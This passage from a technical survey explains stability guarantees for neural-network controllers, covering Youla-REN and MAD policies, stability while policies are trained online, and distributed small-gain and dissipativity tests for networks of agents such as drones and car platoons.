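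For ordinary finite-gain stability, the earlier result carries over. Any finite-gain $Q$ gives a finite-gain loop, and if the base controller itself has finite gain, every finite-gain loop arises in this way. Contraction also carries over when the policy observes the whole state and has an exact model. With a nonlinear plant, a partial view of the state and unknown disturbances all at once, contraction can fail. Their counterexample has the plant and observer

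$$x_{k+1}=0.5|x_k|+u_k+w_k,\qquad \hat x_{k+1}=0.5|\hat x_k|+u_k,$$

written here without a reference signal, and the Youla parameter $u=\min(2.5-5\tilde y,\,0)$ with $\tilde y=x-\hat x$. Under a constant disturbance of 2, runs from different starting states settle into different trajectories. The absolute values prevent the action from canceling out of the estimation error, so $Q$ can influence its own input.

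That influence is limited because the error obeys $|\tilde y_{k+1}|\le0.5|\tilde y_k|+|w_k|$ whatever the actions are, so under this disturbance it eventually stays within about 4. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between two runs shrinks until it lies in a tube whose radius is proportional to the largest disturbance. Limiting the incremental gain of $Q$ by a small-gain condition can restore full contraction or allow for an inaccurate model. The plant gain in this condition is the gain from the network's output to the surprises, which is often much smaller than the gain to the raw measurements.

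### Experiments with Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, training all policies with gradients computed through the simulator. In one task, the cost counted only the size of the control action, with a heavy penalty above a threshold. Doing nothing would minimize this cost but leave the nonlinear plant unstable. The Youla-REN kept the loop stable while lowering the cost well below that of the base controller.

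Another task used a two-state linear plant whose optimal controller is close to the edge of instability. The baseline was a *residual* policy with the same base controller and a REN that received raw measurements instead of surprises. Over ten seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost, and the residual policy never came close to that cost. Some residual policies scored better than the base controller over the training period of 100 simulated seconds but proved unstable in longer runs.

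The last task was a linearized cart-pole whose pole mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. They limited the incremental gain of the REN, using a filter that allows stronger responses at high frequencies. The resulting policy was stable over the whole range and performed almost as well as the best time-invariant linear controller designed for each mass. A residual policy with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles when the run continued past the training period. Networks without a base controller often failed to find a stabilizing policy.

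They then removed one component at a time. Using a linear $Q$ or a network without the filter raised the final cost, but feeding the REN raw measurements raised it most, because the small-gain condition, including the filters' own scaling, allowed the Youla version a gain more than 200 times as large as the residual version's. The guarantee therefore reduced performance only slightly in this task, since the observer had removed most of the loop.

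### Free direction, bounded magnitude

Furieri and colleagues point out a practical weakness of disturbance feedback. A simple rule such as $u=-x$ has no memory, but the equivalent operator $M$ has to reproduce how the closed loop responds to past disturbances. For a nonlinear plant, the network would have to learn much of the plant's behavior just to imitate a proportional controller. Their magnitude-and-direction (MAD) policies let a network respond to the state itself:

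$$u_k=\big|M_k(w)+a_k(x_0)\big|\;D_k(x),\qquad |D_k(x)|\le1 .$$

The magnitude comes from a stable operator $M$ and a finite-energy signal $a$ that depends on the starting state. The direction $D$ can be any neural network whose final tanh layer keeps its output within the limit.

Stability follows from the bound $|u_k|\le|M_k(w)+a_k(x_0)|$, which holds at every moment. The action therefore has finite energy whenever the disturbance does, and because the plant is stable, the state has finite energy too. The direction network closes a feedback loop through the state, but it can only shrink or turn the action, so the bound still holds. The gain condition for model error carries over unchanged for the same reason. The guarantee bounds energy but not the distance between runs, so unlike the theorem for linear plants with a Youla-REN, it does not exclude policies that react very differently to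 nearly identical states.

Without a plant model, one can drop $M$ and keep $u_k=|a_k(x_0)|\,D_k(x)$. This policy is stable with every stable plant, and standard model-free reinforcement learning can train it. However, $a$ has finite energy, so it must decay to zero. A frequency controller of this kind would respond less and less to new changes in load, however large, because its permitted action shrinks with the time since it was switched on.

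The task in the experiment ends before this matters. Two simulated vehicles had to cross paths in a narrow corridor without colliding and stop at their targets. A proportional controller made the plant stable but did not prevent collisions. Furieri and colleagues trained all policies with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The MAD and disturbance-feedback policies had about 1,900 parameters each, and an ordinary feedforward network had about 450.

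In the main test, the two vehicles swapped starting areas, so their paths no longer crossed. MAD policies did much better than disturbance feedback in this unfamiliar situation and about as well as the ordinary network, which has no stability guarantee. The model-free version also did about as well, but learned more slowly than the version with a model. These results appear as learning curves, without final values.

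Later designs reuse the idea. *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) puts a MAD policy inside a scheme that also enforces state constraints. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) combines a linear feedback law with learnable Youla dynamics and an optional direction term. This architecture covers every smooth controller that makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable, including controllers for plants that no policy can stabilize globally. The stability guarantee is also local, so a region of attraction exists, but the architecture does not determine its size.

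### How many stable policies a network can reach

The converse theorems cover all stable operators, but a computer can search only those that a network can represent. Furieri and colleagues object that no known approximator can represent every stable operator without also representing unstable ones, and that no one has shown how well a network of a given size covers the stable ones. A search over disturbance-feedback policies might therefore miss the best one. This could hurt performance but not stability, since every policy the search reaches is stable.

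Wang, Barbara and colleagues prove that for any contracting system with finite incremental gain, any bound on the input and any tolerance, some recurrent equilibrium network (REN) matches the system's output to within that tolerance at all times. The proof works because old inputs affect such a system's output less and less over time, so a network that uses a long enough stretch of recent inputs can approximate the system.

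The theorem covers fewer operators than are needed to answer the objection. For example, it excludes $y=w\sin w$ over inputs of all sizes, because that function has infinite incremental gain. The theorem also bounds the peak of the error but not its energy, and a small error that doesn't decay to zero has infinite energy. It doesn't establish how many neurons a given tolerance requires, or whether the approximating REN can satisfy a prescribed gain bound. Such a bound matters when the model is inaccurate, because the policy's gain must then stay below a specific value.

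Furieri and colleagues respond by requiring less of the approximator. They prove that, for any family of operators $M$, MAD policies can produce every behavior that disturbance feedback can produce with the same family. In principle, the output of $M$ only has to be large enough, since the direction term can scale the action down as needed. This works exactly only if the direction term can depend on the whole history of states. Their definition allows this, but in their experiment the term depended only on the current state.

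The experiments offer some evidence that the gap is small in practice, but not all of them test it. In the two-state task, the optimal controller is linear, and RENs contain every stable linear system, so the near-optimal cost mainly shows that training worked. The cart-pole with an unknown mass is a better test, because a linear $Q$ did clearly worse there, while a nonlinear $Q$ nearly matched controllers that were given the mass. But the cart-pole has four states, and none of these experiments gives a comparable result for a plant as large as the twenty-state grid.

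## Stability while the policy is still being trained

The certificates for trained networks and most stable-by-design architectures assume that the weights stay fixed while the loop runs. This assumption holds when training proceeds in episodes, with the plant restarted and the weights fixed for each one, so every episode has its own certificate. But when a controller learns on a running plant, each new policy starts from the state the previous one left behind, and the loop can become unstable even if each policy is stable on its own.

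### Two stable policies that fail in alternation

Take a plant with two states that simply copies its input, $x_{k+1}=u_k$, and two linear policies $u=K_1x$ and $u=K_2x$ with

$$K_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

One step of $K_1$ replaces the first component of the state with twice the second, and the second with zero. Another step of $K_1$ then makes both components zero. $K_2$ does the same with the components swapped, so each policy brings every starting state to zero in two steps.

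If $K_1$ and $K_2$ alternate, starting with $K_1$ at the state $(0,1)$, the next four states are $(2,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(8,0)$ and $(0,16)$. The state grows fourfold every two steps.

Each policy has a valid storage function. Under $K_1$, $V_1=x_1^2+20x_2^2$ falls to at most a fifth of its value at every step, and $V_2=20x_1^2+x_2^2$ does the same under $K_2$. But a single step of $K_2$ can multiply $V_1$ by 80, so the certificate for $K_1$ does not hold while $K_2$ acts.

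If the switching eventually stops, the last policy still brings this loop to zero from any state. But ten rounds of alternation before then multiply the state by about a million. Many certificates for tanh networks hold only in a region around the equilibrium, and a transient of that size would leave that region.

### One storage function for a whole set of policies

Switching is harmless if a single function $V$ works for every policy in the set. Suppose they all satisfy

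$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le\gamma^2|w_k|^2-|y_k|^2$$

with the same $V$ and the same $\gamma$. The inequality then holds at every step, whichever policy is acting, and summing it over time gives the L2 bound $\gamma$ for any sequence of weights.

If the 2 in both matrices is replaced with a positive number $s$, each policy alone is stable for any $s$. The function $V=|x|^2$ decreases under both policies if $s<1$, while for $s\ge1$ the alternating loop does not settle. Requiring a common function therefore excludes many policies that are stable when frozen, but in this example it excludes only pairs that can fail when the loop alternates between them.

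The small-gain test for memoryless policies and the semidefinite program of Jin and Lavaei both provide a common function automatically, because each uses only limits that all the policies share. Jin and Lavaei's theorem requires the policy to stay within the derivative limits at all times but does not restrict how fast the policy changes.

Certificates computed from the weights usually have a different matrix $P$ for each network, and so do freely parametrized RENs. Some other architectures have parts that can change at any time without breaking the stability guarantee. For example, the stability proof for the MAD policies of Furieri and colleagues requires only that the direction network's output never exceed 1 in size, so one could retrain that network at every step as long as the operator that sets the magnitude stays fixed.

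### Waiting between updates

Without a common function, one can hold each policy for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. Suppose each policy shrinks its own storage function to at most a fraction $\rho$ per step, and switching from one function to another raises the value by at most a factor $\mu$. If every policy acts for at least $\tau$ steps, the loop settles provided that

$$\mu\,\rho^{\tau}<1 .$$

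For $K_1$ and $K_2$, $\rho=1/5$ and $\mu=20$. A dwell time of two steps is enough, since $\mu\rho^2=20/25=0.8<1$. A dwell time of one step gives $\mu\rho=4$, and switching at every step does make the loop unstable.

Slow change means $\mu$ is close to 1. If $\rho=0.98$, the policy can change at every step as long as each update raises the storage function by less than about 2 percent. Every policy along the way must still be stable when held fixed. Moving gradually in a straight line from $K_1$ to $K_2$ fails this condition, because the policy halfway between them swaps the two states without shrinking them. Shrinking $K_1$ to zero before building up $K_2$ avoids the problem.

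The projection method of Gu and colleagues computes a new $P$ at each update, so each certificate covers only a controller that is held fixed. If the same $c$ and $\rho$ hold for all the controllers, and $x$ includes the controller's memory, their decay bound $|x_k|\le c\rho^k|x_0|$ also gives a dwell time: each controller must be kept for enough steps $\tau$ that $c\rho^\tau<1$. This does not work for their two pendulum tasks, where they set $\rho=1$ and $c\rho^\tau$ therefore never falls below 1.

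The timing of a switch can also depend on the state. One rule accepts a new policy only when its storage function, evaluated at the current state, is less than half the value that the previous policy's storage function had when that policy started. In the example, $K_1$ starts at $(0,1)$ with $V_1=20$. After one step the state is $(2,0)$ and $V_2=80$, so the rule rejects the switch. After another step the state is zero and switching is safe.

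*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses bounds on the gain of neural controllers to derive conditions under which a new controller can take over on a nonlinear plant. It gives two schemes, one that schedules updates in time and one that triggers them based on the state, and both keep the loop stable after any number of updates. The guarantee does not depend on how well the new controller performs, so the optimizer can stop early when time is short. In simulations with changing objectives and disturbances, the method performed better than a fixed controller and better than updating without these conditions.

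### Kretchmar's boxes in weight space

Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001) distinguished frozen from changing weights for reinforcement learning in *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability*. In the dissertation behind that work, Kretchmar argues that testing the network after every update is not enough, because such tests do not cover the transition from one set of weights to the next.

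Kretchmar certifies stability for a range of network weights. A small network with one layer of tanh neurons adds its output to that of an existing controller. For the analysis, Kretchmar replaces each neuron with an unknown gain between 0 and 1, and each weight $W_i$ with the range from $W_i(1-b_i)$ to $W_i(1+b_i)$. If the loop is stable for every variation within these ranges, learning can change the weights freely within their ranges without destabilizing the loop.

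The training algorithm alternates between two phases. In the stability phase, it scales all the $b_i$ by a common factor until the loop barely passes the test. In the learning phase, it updates the weights until the next update would leave the box, then computes a new box around the current weights. Training on a simple positioning task took five boxes. The boxes do not change the path the weights take unless it approaches the edge of the certifiable region, where the boxes shrink toward zero size and learning stops.

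Kretchmar used two stability tests. One computes the *structured singular value*, $\mu$, which must be below 1. The available Matlab software assumed that the uncertain parts were linear and did not change with time, so Kretchmar treated its result as an indicator rather than a proof. The other test uses integral quadratic constraints and allows the weights to change, but limits both their range and their rate of change. Anderson and colleagues translate this rate into a limit on the learning rate. In continuous time, a weight that jumps at each update exceeds any limit on its rate of change, so applying the test strictly would require changing the weights gradually.

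The theorems cover weights that stay within a single box. A run through five boxes relies on five certificates, and the proofs do not provide one storage function for all of them, so the switching problem remains when the weights move from one box to another. This matters little if there are only a few boxes and the certificates hold for all states, but learning that never ends would also need a dwell time or a common storage function.

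Kretchmar also trained a controller for a mass on a spring, once with each stability test and once with neither. All three runs ended with similar weights. In a simulation, the total squared tracking error was 76.3 with the learned controller and 246.6 with the existing controller alone. Kretchmar had tuned the existing controller poorly to leave room for improvement, so the reduction is not evidence that learning beats good conventional design.

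The run without a stability test passed through weights that made the mass oscillate indefinitely. With those weights frozen, $\mu$ was 1.3 and the other test failed too. The experiment therefore shows that training can pass through an unstable policy on the way to a stable one, but it doesn't demonstrate the effect in the $K_1$ and $K_2$ example, where every frozen policy is stable.

Anderson and colleagues report a harder test on a simulated distillation column, in which the plant's two input gains differed from the model's by 20 percent in opposite directions. The squared error was 0.646 with a conventional controller and 0.286 with a robust one. Adding the learning network to the robust controller reduced the error by a further 15 percent, to 0.243. Learning without the constraints eventually performed just as well, but the loop was unstable for periods during training.

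In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) extend the approach to recurrent networks, which have memory. They compute a range of weights and train the network within it. Jin and Lavaei object that these methods need the exact weights and a new safe region at each iteration, which quickly becomes intractable as networks grow. Kretchmar's network for the spring task had only three hidden neurons. Limiting the network's derivatives instead avoids recalculating the safe region.

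### Keeping each update inside the set

A certificate for a set of policies is useful only if training keeps the policy in that set, and ordinary gradient steps do not ensure this. Furieri and colleagues cite an earlier result that standard policy-gradient algorithms can destabilize even a linear plant with a quadratic cost unless the step size suits the plant.

**Penalties.** Jin and Lavaei add two terms to the training loss. One is

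$$\sum_t|u_{t-1}-\pi(x_t)|^2 ,$$

which discourages abrupt changes in the action from one step to the next. The other penalizes the squared derivatives of the policy along the observed trajectories. Their printed formula differentiates with respect to the weights, but the certificate needs limits on the derivatives with respect to the observations. They choose coefficients that make each penalty about 1 to 5 percent of the main loss. Penalties make steep policies less likely but cannot rule them out, and they have no direct effect at states that the training runs never visit.

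The training algorithm also has a *trust region*, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions before and after each update, averaged over visited states. If the actions are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence at each state is $|\Delta u|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta u$ is the change in the mean action. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a limit of 0.01, the root-mean-square change is at most about 0.014. This resembles a slow-change condition, but it doesn't limit the change at every state, and many small updates can still add up to an unstable policy.

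**Rescaling.** Jin and Lavaei enforce the limit itself by shrinking the network after an update. Suppose the certificate allows a Lipschitz constant of $\ell^\circ$ and the updated network has the larger value $\ell$. With $n$ layers, they multiply every weight matrix by

$$\Big(\frac{\ell^\circ}{\ell}\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If three layers have spectral norms of 2, 2 and 1, the product is 4. To meet a limit of 0.5, each layer is scaled by 0.5, which gives norms of 1, 1 and 0.5 and a product of exactly 0.5. With a tighter estimate of $\ell$, the result must be checked again, because rescaling the inner layers also changes how far the neurons saturate. Jin and Lavaei also describe shrinking only the last layer, which works with any valid estimate of $\ell$ because it multiplies the whole policy by one factor.

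The algorithm must rescale the new weights before the controller uses them on the plant. Rescaling is also imprecise, because a single excessive derivative forces the algorithm to weaken every response. In a power-grid simulation, training without limits on the derivatives eventually destabilized the grid.

**Projection.** Moving the updated weights to nearby certified ones, as Gu and colleagues do, can correct some responses without weakening all of them. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) applies this idea to a fixed region $\Omega$ and a fixed function $V$. For every state $x$ in $\Omega$, with next state $x^+$ under the policy, the conditions are

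$$x^+\in\Omega,\qquad V(x^+)-V(x)\le-(1-c)\,\alpha(|x-x_e|),$$

where $x_e$ is the equilibrium, $\alpha$ sets a reference rate of decrease, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that rate that a policy can give up. The actions must also stay within the actuator's limits.

The paper states the result for each frozen policy. Because $V$ and $\Omega$ do not change, the same inequality also applies when the policy is updated on a running plant, as long as $c$ has a common upper limit below 1 across all the policies. The conditions must hold at every state in $\Omega$. Checking them at sampled states proves this only with an additional bound on how much the expressions can change between samples.

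### Exploration noise that never fades

Jin and Lavaei assume that the exploration noise has finite total energy. If its standard deviation at step $k$ is $\sigma_k$, the expected energy is $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$. This sum is finite if $\sigma_k$ shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step or in proportion to $1/k$, but infinite if $\sigma_k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, even though $\sigma_k$ still goes to zero. A controller that keeps learning to follow a changing plant has to keep exploring, so its noise also has infinite energy.

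For such noise, the L2 bound $\gamma$ still limits the long-run RMS output. With a common storage function, this limit holds even while the weights change.

Certificates that hold only in a region can also fail because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Suppose the state is certain to stay in the region as long as the noise never exceeds five standard deviations. A single sample exceeds this limit with a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million, or about once every ten hours at 50 steps per second. Truncating the noise at a fixed size solves this problem, because a certificate for bounded disturbances then applies.

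The learner can also explore by varying the policy's weights instead of adding noise to its actions. If every variation stays inside a set with a common storage function, exploration adds no outside input and the finite-energy assumption is unnecessary. But the exploration fades as the plant settles. When every policy in the set gives zero action at the equilibrium, a plant at rest there produces no new information.

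### When each update moves the equilibrium

Biases in the network usually violate the condition $\pi(0)=0$, and each update can change the offset $b_t=\pi_t(0)$. One can write the policy as

$$\pi_t(y)=\big[\pi_t(y)-\pi_t(0)\big]+b_t .$$

The bracket has the same derivatives as the original policy and is zero at $y=0$, so the certificate applies to it. The offset $b_t$ then acts as an additional disturbance, which has infinite energy if it approaches a nonzero constant.

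In the one-state loop $\dot x=-0.5x+b_t$, the resting point for the current offset $b_t$ is $2b_t$. If training keeps switching the offset between 0 and 0.1, the state keeps moving between 0 and 0.2. The state can settle if the updates get smaller. The L2 norm over time of the distance between the state and the current resting point is at most the initial distance plus the total distance the resting point moves. If the resting point moves by 0.2 at the first update and half as far at each later one, the total is 0.4, and the state converges to the final resting point.

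Kretchmar leaves the bias weight out of the stability test because it multiplies a constant and does not amplify any signal. This is reasonable for bounding the gain, but Kretchmar's definition of stability also requires the signals to approach fixed points, which they cannot do while changes in the bias keep moving those points.

A simple remedy is to subtract the network's output at zero and apply $u=\pi_t(y)-\pi_t(0)$. This keeps the equilibrium in place throughout training and requires one extra evaluation of the network after each update. The projection method above imposes a similar requirement by accepting only policies that keep the plant at rest at $x_e$. The restriction is a drawback when the plant needs a constant nonzero action, for instance to supply a permanent increase in load. The conventional controller can then provide the constant part by integrating the error over time.

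Barbara and colleagues argue that stability about one known equilibrium is too narrow a goal for learned policies, which have to work in a wide range of conditions, including some not seen in training, so they use contraction instead. If contraction can be proved for all the weights with one incremental storage function, two runs with the same history of weight changes approach each other even while the equilibrium moves. Once the effect of the starting state fades, any remaining motion comes from the weight updates, provided there are no other disturbances.

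## Combining gains across a network of agents

In a power grid, each generator can have its own policy, possibly trained by a different company. A single certificate for the whole grid would require every company's model and a very large computation. *Dissipativity-Based Distributed Stability Analysis for Networks with Heterogeneous Nonlinear Agents* (Jang, LoCicero and Bridgeman, 2025) estimates that bounding the gain of $N$ connected linear systems with $n$ states each takes on the order of $(Nn)^6$ operations. Bounding their gains one at a time takes on the order of $N\,n^6$, which is ten billion times fewer for 100 systems. But separate bounds are useful only if they can be combined into a result about the network. In this section, an *agent* is a plant together with its policy, such as a generator with its controller, and each agent is stable on its own.

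### Stable agents that fail together

Suppose two agents $\dot x_i=-x_i+e_i$ have outputs $y_i=x_i$. Each has an L2 gain of 1, and its state decays to zero without input. If each agent's input is 1.5 times the other's output plus a disturbance $w_i$, the sum $s=x_1+x_2$ obeys $\dot s=0.5\,s+w_1+w_2$ and grows exponentially, because each agent's output is amplified before it reaches the other.

For a network, let agent $i$ have L2 bound $g_i$ and input $e_i=\sum_jh_{ij}y_j+w_i$, where $h_{ij}$ is the strength of the coupling from agent $j$. The *gain matrix* $\Gamma$ has entries $\Gamma_{ij}=g_i|h_{ij}|$, which limit how strongly agent $j$'s output can drive agent $i$'s. For signals cut off at time $T$,

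$$\|y_i\|_T\le\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}\|y_j\|_T+g_i\|w_i\|_T+\beta_i .$$

Collect the norms $\|y_i\|_T$ in a vector $\eta$ and the remaining terms in a vector $b$. The inequalities become $\eta\le\Gamma\eta+b$, entry by entry. Since $\Gamma$ has no negative entries, one can substitute the inequality into itself $k$ times:

$$\eta\le\Gamma^k\eta+(I+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1})\,b .$$

The *spectral radius* of $\Gamma$ is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, $\Gamma^k$ shrinks to zero and the sum converges to $(I-\Gamma)^{-1}$, so $\eta\le(I-\Gamma)^{-1}b$. Letting $T$ grow then gives an L2 bound for the network. With two agents, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{\Gamma_{12}\Gamma_{21}}$, so the test reduces to the small-gain theorem for two systems.

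Suppose the cross-gains are 0.5 and 1.5. The radius is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.866$, so the pair passes even though one agent amplifies the other's signal. If both agents have gain 1,

$$(I-\Gamma)^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}4&2\\6&4\end{bmatrix},$$

so a disturbance of norm 1 at agent 1 produces an output of norm at most 6 at agent 2. For the one-state agents above, with positive couplings, a very slowly varying disturbance comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

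The number of agents matters as much as the strength of each coupling. If every agent drives every other with gain 0.3, the spectral radius of the gain matrix is $0.3(N-1)$, so four agents pass the test with 0.9 and five fail with 1.2. With one-state agents and positive couplings, the five-agent network is actually unstable, because the sum of its states obeys $\dot s=0.2\,s$ without disturbances.

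The same idea works when the gains are functions instead of numbers, as in input-to-state stability. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, replace the spectral radius with a condition on a nonlinear gain matrix. Roughly, applying the gains to any nonzero vector of signal sizes must make at least one entry smaller. For linear gains, *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows that this condition holds exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. *Small gain theorems for general networks of heterogeneous infinite-dimensional systems* (2019) treats bounds that add up the neighbors' effects and bounds that use only the largest one. The second kind of bound is a much stronger assumption about each agent, but if it holds with gains of 0.3, a network with any number of agents satisfies the condition, because the product of gains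 around every cycle is below 1.

### Weighted storage functions

If the coupling in the all-to-all example is $-0.3$ instead of $0.3$, the gain matrix is the same, so five agents still fail the test. Yet the network is stable for any number of agents, because each one now pushes the others back toward zero. A test that uses the sign needs more information about each agent than its gain.

Storage functions can carry this information. Suppose each agent has a storage function $V_i$ with

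$$\dot V_i\le y_i^\top Q_iy_i+2\,y_i^\top S_ie_i+e_i^\top R_ie_i .$$

An L2 bound $g$ is the case $Q_i=-I$, $S_i=0$, $R_i=g^2I$. *Passivity* is the case $Q_i=R_i=0$, $S_i=\tfrac12I$, for which $\dot V_i\le y_i^\top e_i$. If $V_i$ is energy, a passive agent never stores more than it receives. Write the couplings as $e=Hy+w$, put the agents' matrices into block-diagonal matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$, and add up the inequalities. Without disturbances, the sum $V$ of the storage functions satisfies $\dot V\le y^\top\bar Qy$, with

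$$\bar Q=Q+SH+H^\top S^\top+H^\top RH .$$

If $\bar Q$ is negative definite, the term $y^\top\bar Qy$ outweighs the terms containing both $y$ and $w$, so the network has a finite L2 gain. Jang and colleagues call this result Vidyasagar's network dissipativity theorem.

One can multiply an agent's storage function and its three matrices by any positive weight, and the choice of weights can decide the outcome. In the example with cross-gains 0.5 and 1.5 and unit agent gains, weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ give

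$$\dot V\le(2.25\,\alpha_2-\alpha_1)\,y_1^2+(0.25\,\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,y_2^2 .$$

Equal weights leave a positive coefficient of 1.25 on $y_1^2$, so the proof fails. With $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_2=1$, both coefficients are negative. For agents described only by gains, suitable weights exist whenever the spectral radius is below 1.

Now return to the coupling of $-0.3$. With $V_i=\tfrac12x_i^2$, each agent satisfies $\dot V_i=-y_i^2+y_ie_i$, which is passivity with an extra margin. Summing over the agents gives

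$$\dot V=-0.7\,|y|^2-0.3\Big(\sum_iy_i\Big)^2+y^\top w\le-0.7\,|y|^2+y^\top w .$$

The network's L2 gain is therefore at most $1/0.7\approx1.43$, however many agents it has.

Passivity also permits couplings of any strength if they conserve power, that is, if $H$ is skew-symmetric ($H^\top=-H$). For two agents with $e_1=k\,y_2+w_1$ and $e_2=-k\,y_1+w_2$, the coupling terms cancel in $\dot V$ and the loop is stable for every $k$, whereas the gain test guarantees stability only for $k<1$. But passivity limits how far an agent's output can lag its input. If each agent is two copies of $\dot x=-x+e$ in series, its gain is still 1 but it is no longer passive, and the same coupling makes the pair unstable above $k=2$.

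### Checking a network without sharing models

An agent has infinitely many valid triples $(Q_i,S_i,R_i)$, and a triple that suits one network may fail in another. Jang and colleagues let the agents adjust their triples together without revealing their dynamics. In their basic algorithm, a coordinator proposes a triple for each agent. Each agent replies with the nearest triple it can prove valid for its own model, and the coordinator then finds the nearest collection that makes $\bar Q$ negative definite. The next round is adjusted using a running total of the differences between the agents' triples and the coordinator's. The process stops when the agents' own triples satisfy the network inequality.

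The coordinator's inequality grows with the network, so a second algorithm splits it into small inequalities for groups of linked agents. Each agent then shares its triple only within its groups. The split needs no extra links if, for example, the couplings form a tree.

Both algorithms proved stability in tests on up to 100 simulated drones, which had slightly different masses and dimensions and used conventional linear controllers. In timing tests on larger networks, treating the whole network as one system took over a terabyte of memory for more than 60 drones. Above 240 drones, the second algorithm was faster than a centralized search for the triples. An earlier method, which fixes one agent's triple before moving to the next, failed on chains of ten or more drones because the early choices left no workable triples for later drones.

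These tests are more informative about computing time than about conservatism. In the 100-drone network, signals never return to an agent that has already passed them on. Ordering the agents along the flow makes the gain matrix triangular with zeros on its diagonal, so its spectral radius is zero and any finite gains are enough for stability. The same is true of a smaller test with three robot arms, though it also shows that the method can handle a mix of a linear agent, an agent with long delays and a nonlinear passive agent.

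The same exchange can help design controllers. In *Consensus-Based Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis* (Jang and Bridgeman, 2026), seven drones jointly computed linear controllers in 7,468 rounds. Four of them were minimizing their L2 gains, which fell from 1.83 to about 1.40. A design that used all the models at once reached 1.33. The design problem is not convex, so convergence is not guaranteed. The framework also allows neural controllers, but the example does not include any.

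### Networks of neural policies

Policies that communicate can also have a stability condition built in. *Optimal distributed control with stability guarantees* (Saccani, Massai and colleagues, 2024) does this for disturbance feedback. It divides the *neural closed-loop map*, the operator that maps reconstructed disturbances to actions, among the agents. Each agent runs a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which receives the agent's own reconstructed disturbance and the outputs of its neighbors' networks.

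The whole map has a finite L2 gain if a weighted sum of the networks' storage functions satisfies an LMI. To avoid solving it during training, Saccani and colleagues derive a formula for each network's gain limit $\gamma_i$. In the simplest case, where every signal is a single number and each network's output is its agent's action, the formula is

$$\gamma_i^2=\frac{\gamma_R^2}{(1+c_i+b_i^2)(r_i\gamma_R^2+1)} .$$

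Here $\gamma_R$ is the desired bound on the whole map, $r_i$ and $c_i$ are the total strengths of the couplings into and out of network $i$, and $b_i$ is a trainable number. Gradient descent can then change every $b_i$ and network weight freely.

The formula is conservative because it bounds eigenvalues by row sums. Suppose two networks feed each other with coupling strength 1 and the desired bound is 10. The formula allows each network a gain of at most 0.70, although the correct limit is 0.91. At 0.70, the gain of the whole map is at most 2.4, far below the desired bound.

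As with a single plant, disturbance feedback requires an accurate model, and the whole connected network must already be stable. Saccani and colleagues demonstrated the method on four simulated vehicles that had to pass through a narrow gap in formation.

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures*, build on passivity instead. Their controller has a state $\xi$ and an energy-like function $E(\xi)$, the *Hamiltonian*, which can be a neural network:

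$$\dot\xi=(J-D)\,\nabla E(\xi)+G\,y,\qquad u=G^\top\nabla E(\xi).$$

The matrix $J$ is skew-symmetric, so it moves energy around without creating any. The diagonal matrix $D$ provides damping, and zeros in $G$ determine which measurements each agent's controller receives. Differentiating the energy along a trajectory gives

$$\dot E=-\nabla E^\top D\,\nabla E+u^\top y .$$

If every entry of $D$ is at least $\varepsilon$ times the largest eigenvalue of $GG^\top$, the damping term removes at least $\varepsilon|u|^2$. Then $\dot E\le u^\top y-\varepsilon|u|^2$, so the controller has an L2 gain of at most $1/\varepsilon$ for any weights. Unlike a standard REN, this design allows storage functions that are not quadratic and keeps the chosen zeros in $G$.

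If the controller is connected to a passive plant that receives $-u$, and $v$ is a measurement error, adding the two storage inequalities gives $\dot V\le u^\top v-\varepsilon|u|^2$ for the total storage $V$. The energy of the action $u$ is therefore bounded however strongly the plant responds. Bounding the plant's output requires a further condition, such as a passivity margin in the plant. A network of plants is passive if each plant is passive and the couplings between them conserve power.

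Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate's experiment does not satisfy this condition. They trained controllers for 64 Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of synchronization, on four different communication networks. In simulation the oscillators synchronized and stayed synchronized after the training period. But the control signal only scales the coupling between oscillators, so it has no effect when all their speeds are equal. The plant's stored energy then stays constant, while passivity would require it to fall whenever $u^\top y$ is negative. The result is therefore evidence that the training works, but the theorem does not guarantee stability in this case.

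### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

In a platoon, each car automatically follows the one ahead. If no car responds to those behind it, the gain matrix is triangular and its spectral radius is zero, so the platoon passes the network test. A disturbance can still grow from car to car. *String stability* requires that disturbances do not grow as they pass from one agent to the next.

Let $x_i$ be car $i$'s deviation from its planned position, and suppose the car accelerates in proportion to its errors in distance and relative speed:

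$$\ddot x_i=(x_{i-1}-x_i)+(\dot x_{i-1}-\dot x_i).$$

Each car is stable by itself, but it amplifies a 0.86 rad/s oscillation of the car ahead by a factor of 1.47. After ten cars, the oscillation is about 46 times as large, so if the lead car oscillates by 10 centimeters at this frequency, the tenth follower oscillates by 4.6 meters. A platoon of any fixed length has a finite L2 gain, but this gain increases without limit as cars join.

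A common remedy is to let the desired gap grow with the car's own speed. With the coefficients above, a gap that grows by at least 0.73 meters for each meter per second of speed keeps the amplification from one car to the next at or below 1 at every frequency.

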